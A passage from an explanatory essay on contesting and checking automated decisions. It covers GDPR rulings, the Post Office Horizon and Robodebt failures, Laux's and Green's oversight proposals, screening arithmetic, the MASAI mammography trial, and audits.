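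*Chevron* resembled preemption, since the agency's reading replaced the court's as long as it stayed within limits. *Skidmore* is closer to the total evidence view, since the court weighs the agency's reading together with everything else. In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies have no special competence in resolving ambiguities in statutes, but courts do. Justice Kagan, dissenting, gave examples of ambiguities that take scientific knowledge to resolve, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. Both may be right about different statutes, which favours *Skidmore* because it lets courts vary the weight they give an agency's reading. But accuracy was only part of the case for *Chevron*. Its defenders also thought that Congress had left certain choices to agencies, which answer to an elected president, and a court has no obvious claim to make those choices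 just because it is better at reading statutes.

Under the *Skidmore* factors, a court would give little weight to a formula's score alone, because it would have no reasoning to assess and couldn't treat the formula's consistency as evidence that it was right. An agency's consistent reading of a clause over 20 years carries weight because the agency could have changed its mind, but a fixed formula always gives the same result for the same inputs. To be persuaded by the score, the court would need tests of how often the formula had been right on similar claims. A tribunal could reasonably ask for the same evidence about a medical assessor who writes only "unfit for work".

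### Contesting automated decisions in Europe

Someone who wants to challenge a score must first show that it determined a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, put their own case and ask for a human to intervene.

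Companies could seemingly avoid all this by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. If a lender refused someone credit, SCHUFA could say it had only supplied a number, while the lender could say its own staff had decided and it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, adds that the Court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

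In the terms used for the benefits office, the Court treated a supposed adviser as a decision-maker because of how others used its advice. That was sensible, but it leaves a hard question of fact. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court had to establish whether the score played a determining role in the refusal. A lender that turns down nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score, or its staff may have reached the same view from the applicants' bank statements. Hiding the score from staff on a sample of applications would show which is happening, but a rejected applicant cannot arrange this.

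A person contesting a decision also needs to know something about how it was made. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU Court of Justice ruled that the explanation she receives must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release. Data Protection Hub's summary says that Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the procedure and principles it applied but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it can be required to show that part privately to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

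The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is often more useful for an appeal than the source code. If she learns that she failed only because of a 2019 bill recorded as unpaid, she can show that she paid it. But if the system gives too much weight to old bills in general, she may not be able to tell that from an accurate explanation of her own result, because only someone who can compare many customers would notice.

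Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that aren't solely automated. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation using a high-risk system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A claimant could therefore ask even if an official who had seen the system's score made the final decision. The article is separate from the high-risk duties that EU legislators postponed in July 2026. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so claimants may get little use from it before those duties apply in December 2027.

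The ban in Article 22 may also weaken. In November 2025, separately from its changes to the AI Act, the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Britain has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most of these automated decisions, though organisations must tell people about them and let them ask for human intervention and contest the result. Losing the ban matters less to claimants than losing the right to contest, provided they know they have that right and someone competent responds when they use it.

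None of these rights would help the Austrian customer if a shop manager had refused her on a hunch. Some of the considerations discussed earlier, on whether automated decisions need more explanation than human ones, also bear on the right to contest a decision. For example, a single fault in a company's written credit policy can affect many customers, as a fault in software can, which suggests that the policy deserves similar scrutiny even if staff apply it by hand.

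### Whether a hearing makes a machine seem fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether ordinary people think that only a human judge can give them a fair hearing. Participants read about court cases and rated how fair the procedure was. Some read that a human judge had decided, others that an AI had. The cases also varied in whether there was a hearing and how understandable the decision was. They included a refund for a damaged camera, bail before trial and a sentence for manslaughter. According to NCSC (2023), an American organisation that advises courts, the person in each case lost.

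People rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, all else being equal. A hearing and a more understandable decision each made the AI seem fairer and narrowed the gap. Chen and colleagues write in a summary that, in some circumstances, people see an AI court as no less fair than a human one. An AI court that hears the defendant may seem as fair as a human court that doesn't, but still less fair than a human court that does.

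Surprisingly, the human judge's advantage in the ratings had more to do with how accurate and thorough people expected the judge to be than with whether the judge understood the litigant's point of view. Some of that advantage could therefore disappear as people come to see AI as accurate, much as the meta-analysis of AI aversion would predict. But the participants had nothing at stake, and someone who has just lost their income may care more about being understood than a participant reading a short scenario about a camera.

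Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, then tested a compromise in two experiments with 7,651 participants. A human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation on sentencing, bail or arbitration but made the final decision. This arrangement removed the fairness gap even when the judge barely scrutinised the recommendation, although the effect was complete only among some groups, including White and conservative participants.

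An agency could make its decisions seem fairer at little expense by adding a quick human signature, but this could harm claimants. Their sense of fairness did not depend on whether the judge did anything that would catch a mistake, and people who think a procedure is fair are presumably less likely to appeal. If the signature persuaded half of the wrongly refused appellants in the earlier example to accept the decision, reviewers would correct 80 refusals instead of 160.

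### When the law presumes that the computer is right

In the Post Office cases, people did contest what the computer showed, and courts convicted them anyway. Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to record transactions in British post office branches, turned out to be faulty. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

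English law was once stricter about computer evidence. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) describes how section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on such evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had worked properly at all relevant times and that no fault had affected its output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

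The presumption can mislead a court even if most computers work most of the time. The court needs to know how often a computer is wrong when it reports a shortfall, which can be far more often than it is wrong overall. Suppose that in one year someone steals from 50 of 10,000 branches, and the software reports those shortfalls correctly but also reports false ones at another 100 branches. It is right about 99 per cent of the branches, but 100 of the 150 shortfalls it reports are false. A court that convicted because the software is generally reliable would be wrong two thirds of the time.

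A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults. In the Lords debate in March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone can assert that a system went wrong without proper access to it (Hansard). The burden of proof fell on the side that couldn't investigate. A human bookkeeper would not have had this advantage, because the defence could have questioned her about her earlier mistakes.

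It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, by a journalist who covered the cases, says that to the best of his knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in proceedings against a subpostmaster. Lawyers may have taken it so much for granted that they didn't need to quote it. But in 2021 the Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. A prosecutor who withholds records can mislead a court under almost any rule of evidence.

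Appeals were too slow to put this right. By the start of 2024, courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions, one case or small group at a time. In May, Parliament quashed most of the rest with a single Act. When the same fault runs through hundreds of cases, proving it once should be enough, and examining each case afresh wastes time.

The presumption was still in force when the Lords debated it in March 2026. The ministry's call for evidence had closed in April 2025, and Lord Beamish complained that the government had put the matter in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. It would have let a court accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. Otherwise, the court would have had to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after talks with the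 minister. According to Lord Arbuthnot in Hansard, the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through court rules instead of legislation. In September 2026 the ministry still listed its consultation only as a closed call for evidence.

The main worry about reform is that trials would take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every phone record and breath test came from a working machine. Chakrabarti's amendment largely addresses this worry, since most such evidence goes unchallenged. Arbuthnot also cited the minister's own letter on other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and neither country's criminal courts have stopped functioning. The rule would still need to require the system's owner to hand over its fault records, because without them a defendant would have no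 basis for a reasonable challenge.

The U.S. Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) discusses a draft Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine output that would face that test if a human expert presented it. Without such a rule, a party might avoid the test by submitting a program's conclusion instead of calling an expert. The draft has not become law, and *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from LCJ, a group that lobbies on civil procedure, notes that the committee planned a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. The draft rests on a sound principle, that a court should hold a machine's conclusion to the same standard as one a person reached by the same method.

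### Why losing appeals did not stop Robodebt

People who appealed against debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme often won, but the scheme continued. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used this automated process to claim back benefits it said it had overpaid. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but for many people the government divided the annual income in their tax records by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight.

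Averaging works for someone with a steady wage. But a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so it looks as though she hid A$13,000 of earnings while on benefit. People with irregular work are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year, so the method failed on the very group the government applied it to.

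The government then expected people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, the government relied on the average. Subpostmasters at least had a trial before a court accepted the computer's figure, whereas these people first received a letter demanding money. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, and it couldn't do that with an average.

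Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. One of them, the law professor Terry Carney, began doing so in 2017. The department accepted its losses in such cases and didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its decisions. The lower level's rulings were private and weren't binding in other cases, so the next person to get a letter couldn't know that others had already won with the same argument. A royal commission later examined this pattern and in 2023 condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

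Shavell argues that the prospect of an appeal disciplines a decision-maker if it would lose something it cares about when the appeal succeeds. That incentive was missing here. Suppose a department sends out 10,000 unlawful demands, 2 per cent of the recipients appeal, and 90 per cent of those win. The department gives up 180 debts and can go on collecting the other 9,820. If it appealed against one of those rulings and lost in public, it might have to give up the rest as well, so it loses least by conceding quietly. An agency that applied an unlawful manual by hand would have the same motive to concede, though it would need many more staff to send the demands.

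The scheme ended after people challenged it in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded in one woman's case that her debt had no legal basis, and in 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million to about 373,000 people, most of whom had never appealed. The scheme might have ended sooner if the department had been required, whenever it lost on a point of law, to appeal or apply the ruling to every other debt calculated the same way.

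## Institutions that check every decision-maker

People who appealed against Robodebt demands could get their own debts cancelled, but they couldn't make the department stop sending new demands. An institution can do more than individual appeals can if it assumes from the start that its officials, systems and reviewers will all sometimes fail, and makes rules for catching their mistakes. Political theorists call this institutionalised distrust.

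### How distrust can support trust

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued in 2000 that democracies foster trust because of the "institutionalization of distrust in the architecture of democracy", and called this the paradox of democracy. Politicians serve limited terms in case they turn out badly, and constitutions divide power because anyone who held all of it might abuse it. Trusting a government bound by such rules is less risky, since citizens can sue it or vote it out if it fails them.

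Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applies this idea to the people who oversee AI. He distinguishes deserving trust from receiving it. Lawmakers can't order people to trust an institution, but they can make it more trustworthy and hope that trust follows. An institution can have one without the other, as in the experiment described earlier, where a judge who barely looked at an algorithm's recommendation still made the procedure seem fairer. Laux doesn't test whether his proposals would make people trust AI more. The case for checks doesn't depend on that, because a claimant benefits when someone catches a mistake in his file, even if he still distrusts the office.

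### Six principles and a rule for each

Laux worries that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. To address both problems, he condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six. Since the principles come from rules for governing people, they suit a panel of doctors as well as the overseers of a scoring system. They are general, so an office has to turn each one into a specific rule.

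Justification means that an office must give reasons for using a system and show that its overseers can do their job. A law could bar the benefits office from using its scoring system until it had published how many of the system's errors officials caught in a test and how many of its correct decisions they reversed. Laux warns that such tests work better for safety than for fairness, because people agree more easily on what counts as an injury than on what counts as a fair decision.

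Periodical mandates limit how long someone can stay in a checking role. An auditor who hopes for another contract may go easy on the client, so the office could change its auditor every four years. But it would then lose someone who had learned how the system works, and Laux accepts that periodical mandates can reduce competence.

Collective decisions protect against a single corrupt or biased person. Once the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act apply, at least two people will normally have to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, before anyone acts on it. Laux notes that pooling two people's judgements almost never improves accuracy, and suggests adding a third person if accuracy is the aim. The benefits office could have three officials decide separately whenever a refusal would take away a claimant's whole income.

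Laux uses "limited competence" to mean that institutions have limited powers. For example, a rule could bar the department that bought a system from appointing the system's auditor. He also suggests letting providers of oversight compete. This could backfire if the organisations under review choose the provider, since a lenient one would attract more business.

Under the principle of justiciability and accountability, people can bring a failure before a court or another body, and someone is held responsible for it. For example, a claimant would have the right to appeal a refusal, and could also receive compensation if computer logs showed that the official who signed it had never opened his file.

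Organisations should be transparent about human oversight as well as the system, because they have an incentive to pretend that a person is involved. The office could state in each refusal letter whether an official read the medical evidence, and publish how often its officials change the system's result.

Laux expects these principles to improve incentives, but he is less sure that they will make overseers more competent. An official who can't recognise a bad refusal won't learn how just because she might be sued. The office therefore also needs evidence about how competent its overseers are.

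### Evidence first, then public approval

Green argues that requirements for human oversight often give false reassurance, and proposes a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, an agency that wants to use an algorithm has to justify it in a written report. Some uses, which for Green include police facial recognition, would be ruled out however accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous tests.

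If a decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make the decision with little or no human involvement. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. In the benefits office, adding up a woman's years of contributions requires little discretion, but deciding whether a hospital stay excuses a missed deadline requires a lot.

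The agency must also test people and the algorithm together before adopting it. Green suggests starting with lay people in a laboratory, which is quick and carries little risk, and then testing the staff who would use the algorithm. Afterwards the agency would keep monitoring the staff, for instance by checking whether their overrides differ by race.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and it can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it at a public meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule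 takes them into account.

Unlike Laux's principles, Green's procedure gives the public a say in whether to use a system at all. Laux pays more attention to the auditors, who may become too friendly with the organisations they check. An office could adopt both proposals.

One weakness of Green's procedure is that people can go on deciding without ever passing such a test. If a system would wrongly refuse 1,000 fewer people a year than the officials do, each year spent reviewing it leaves 1,000 more people wrongly refused a benefit. Green points out that rejecting an algorithm doesn't have to mean leaving things as they are, but his default still favours existing human decision-makers. It would be fairer to make the agency publish its officials' error rates in the same report as the system's.

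### What a second screener adds

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how organisations should combine the judgements of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. Their model also applies to benefit claims. Suppose that officials make errors independently, and that each approves 90 per cent of good claims and 20 per cent of bad ones.

Two officials judge claims independently, and each approves 90 per cent of good claims and 20 per cent of bad ones. If both must approve a claim, they pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of good claims and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of bad ones. If one approval is enough, a claim fails only when both refuse it, so they pass 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99 per cent of good claims and 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36 per cent of bad ones. In *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz call the first arrangement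 a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy. They explain that if one screener approves a share *p* of some type of case, a hierarchy of two approves *p*² and a polyarchy of two approves *p*(2 − *p*).

The table applies these rates to 1,000 claims, of which 700 are good. A second official reads a claim only if her answer could change the result, and a third reads it only if the first two disagree.

| Rule | Good claims refused | Bad claims paid | Readings |
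|---|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 70 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Two officials must both approve | 133 | 12 | 1,690 |
| Either of two officials may approve | 7 | 108 | 1,310 |
| Two out of three must approve | 20 | 31 | 2,222 |

Requiring both officials to approve produces 145 errors, more than the 130 that one official makes alone, and takes 690 more readings. An agency that mainly wanted to avoid paying bad claims might still choose it. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the total harm is 410 units with one official, 677 when both officials must approve, and 143 when either may approve. A majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than one official and lowers the harm to about 130 units, but it needs about 900 more readings than letting either of two officials approve, which is a lot of work for a small gain. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*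 (1988) likewise weighs the benefits of committees against the hours they take and the delays they cause.

These gains disappear if the second official always copies the first. Under either rule, the pair then approves 90 per cent of good claims and 20 per cent of bad ones, the same as one official would. If the second official copies half the time and judges independently the rest of the time, requiring both to approve lets through 12 per cent of bad claims instead of 4.

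A reviewer who sees the machine's answer before judging may copy it in the same way, which is a reason to record her own answer first. But if the machine's answer is hidden until then, she can't use it to decide which files need more attention. A large medical trial tested a compromise.

### One radiologist or two

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. According to a meta-analysis cited by Lång (2023), double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reading. The second reading therefore changes the result for very few women, and many countries are short of radiologists.

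The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readings without AI. In the AI group, a system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total.

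Radiologists could see the score from the start. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans, but the researchers told radiologists to reveal these marks only at the end of a reading. A radiologist could refer a difficult scan to a meeting of two colleagues, and people always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. The table combines these with the earlier results, and its interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

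| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

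The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and screening found more cancers without a measurable rise in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times that of the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed, as intended, that AI support did not raise this rate by 20 per cent or more. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, which Lund University announced as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The researchers say the study was not powered to show superiority (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

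Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Early treatment may still help these women, but some may have had cancers that would never have harmed them. Reassuringly, the AI group did not have more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless. It will take longer to establish whether AI support saves lives.

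The radiologists may have improved with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. In the whole trial, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the system and learned to trust it when they heard the results of further tests on the women they had recalled.

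The researchers showed radiologists the AI's score to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Cancer is rare among scans with a low score, so a radiologist who sees one has reason to be slower to recall the woman, while a high score is a reason to search harder. The radiologists didn't simply obey the system. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women whose scans were in roughly the highest-risk 1 per cent, although the researchers had told them to recall all of these women unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

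So a reviewer can see a machine's score first and still judge for herself. But MASAI compared two complete procedures and can't show whether radiologists would have done better without seeing the score. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this procedure did better than conventional reading, though two radiologists still had to read every scan.

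MASAI took place in one part of Sweden with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they can't tell whether the system served some groups worse. Screening with AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), a type that is often hard to see. The difference may be chance but is worth monitoring. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, which used Norwegian data, found that both the version from the trial and a newer one gave the top score to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, most scans of these cancers would have had only one reader.

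### Planted cases and random audits

Airport security screeners have an even harder task than radiologists, because almost no bag contains a weapon. Many airports use software that occasionally inserts an image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, then displays a message saying it was a test. These tests show the airport which screeners are still alert and give screeners feedback they otherwise rarely get.

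People easily miss rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Planted errors may therefore improve an official's attention as well as measure it. But if an office plants many errors for a month and then stops, its officials will probably catch a smaller share of errors afterwards.

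Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that when targets become more common, people mainly become more willing to report one. An official may therefore catch more wrong refusals but also reverse more correct ones. Her office must remove planted claims before anyone pays them, and vary them enough that officials can't recognise them.

A random audit, unlike a planted claim, can find mistakes that nobody expected. An experienced assessor takes a random sample of finished decisions, including refusals that nobody appealed, and decides each claim again without seeing the score or the original result. If she finds 40 wrong refusals in a sample of 400, the true rate is probably between 7 and 13 per cent. But if a fault affects only a type of claim that makes up one in 50, the sample will contain about eight such claims, so the office should also draw extra samples of unusual claims.

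Audits can also deter misconduct. In an Indonesian experiment published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 per cent reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, while encouraging villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. The weak effect of participation is a reason for caution about Green's second stage, although approving a computer system is a different task from checking a road builder's accounts.

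### Auditors from outside

An office's own auditors may have learned from its manual and may depend on its managers for promotion. Outside auditors avoid these problems but can have others. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

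In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned more for accurate reports. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most, but it is good evidence that auditors' honesty depends on how they get their work and pay.

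Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. The value of these audits will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone repeats their tests. Developers often release several models a year, so an annual audit may cover a model that most customers no longer use. A benefits office will also still have to test how often its own officials catch a chatbot's mistakes, because an audit of the developer cannot measure that.

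### What checking costs

Checks take time, and claimants may have nothing to live on while they wait. If two officials must both approve each of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example, everyone the first official approves has to wait for the second, including 630 people with good claims. If approval from either official is enough, those 630 are paid at once, and only people the first official refuses have to wait.

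A second official can also make the first less careful. Sah and Stiglitz note that how an organisation arranges its decisions affects both the errors individuals make and how those errors combine. Suppose two officials must both approve a claim, and each relies on the other so much that she approves 45 per cent of bad claims instead of 20. Together they approve about 20 per cent, as many as one careful official would. The office can discourage this by recording each official's decision separately and checking both. Its managers should still be held responsible for the system they chose, or they will blame whoever signed last.

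Audits can become what the accounting scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification" in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor can quickly confirm that every refusal has a signature without learning whether any refusal was right. To find out whether its auditors do more than this, an office can give them some files with known faults.

Auditors need checking too, as do the people who check them. Sampling keeps the work manageable. If auditors re-examine 2 per cent of 30,000 claims, they read 600, and a reviewer who re-examines 2 per cent of those reads only 12. The reviewer may also be wrong, but no one needs final authority over every decision. Officials can report faults in the system, and the office can use the system's record to look for officials whose decisions are inconsistent. Claimants can appeal to a tribunal, whose rulings a higher court can correct.

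These checks work only if somebody has to act on what they reveal, and the tribunal's rulings on Robodebt did not ensure that anyone would. The reviewer who reads the last 12 files should also have learned the job from something other than the office's manual, or she may share its mistakes.
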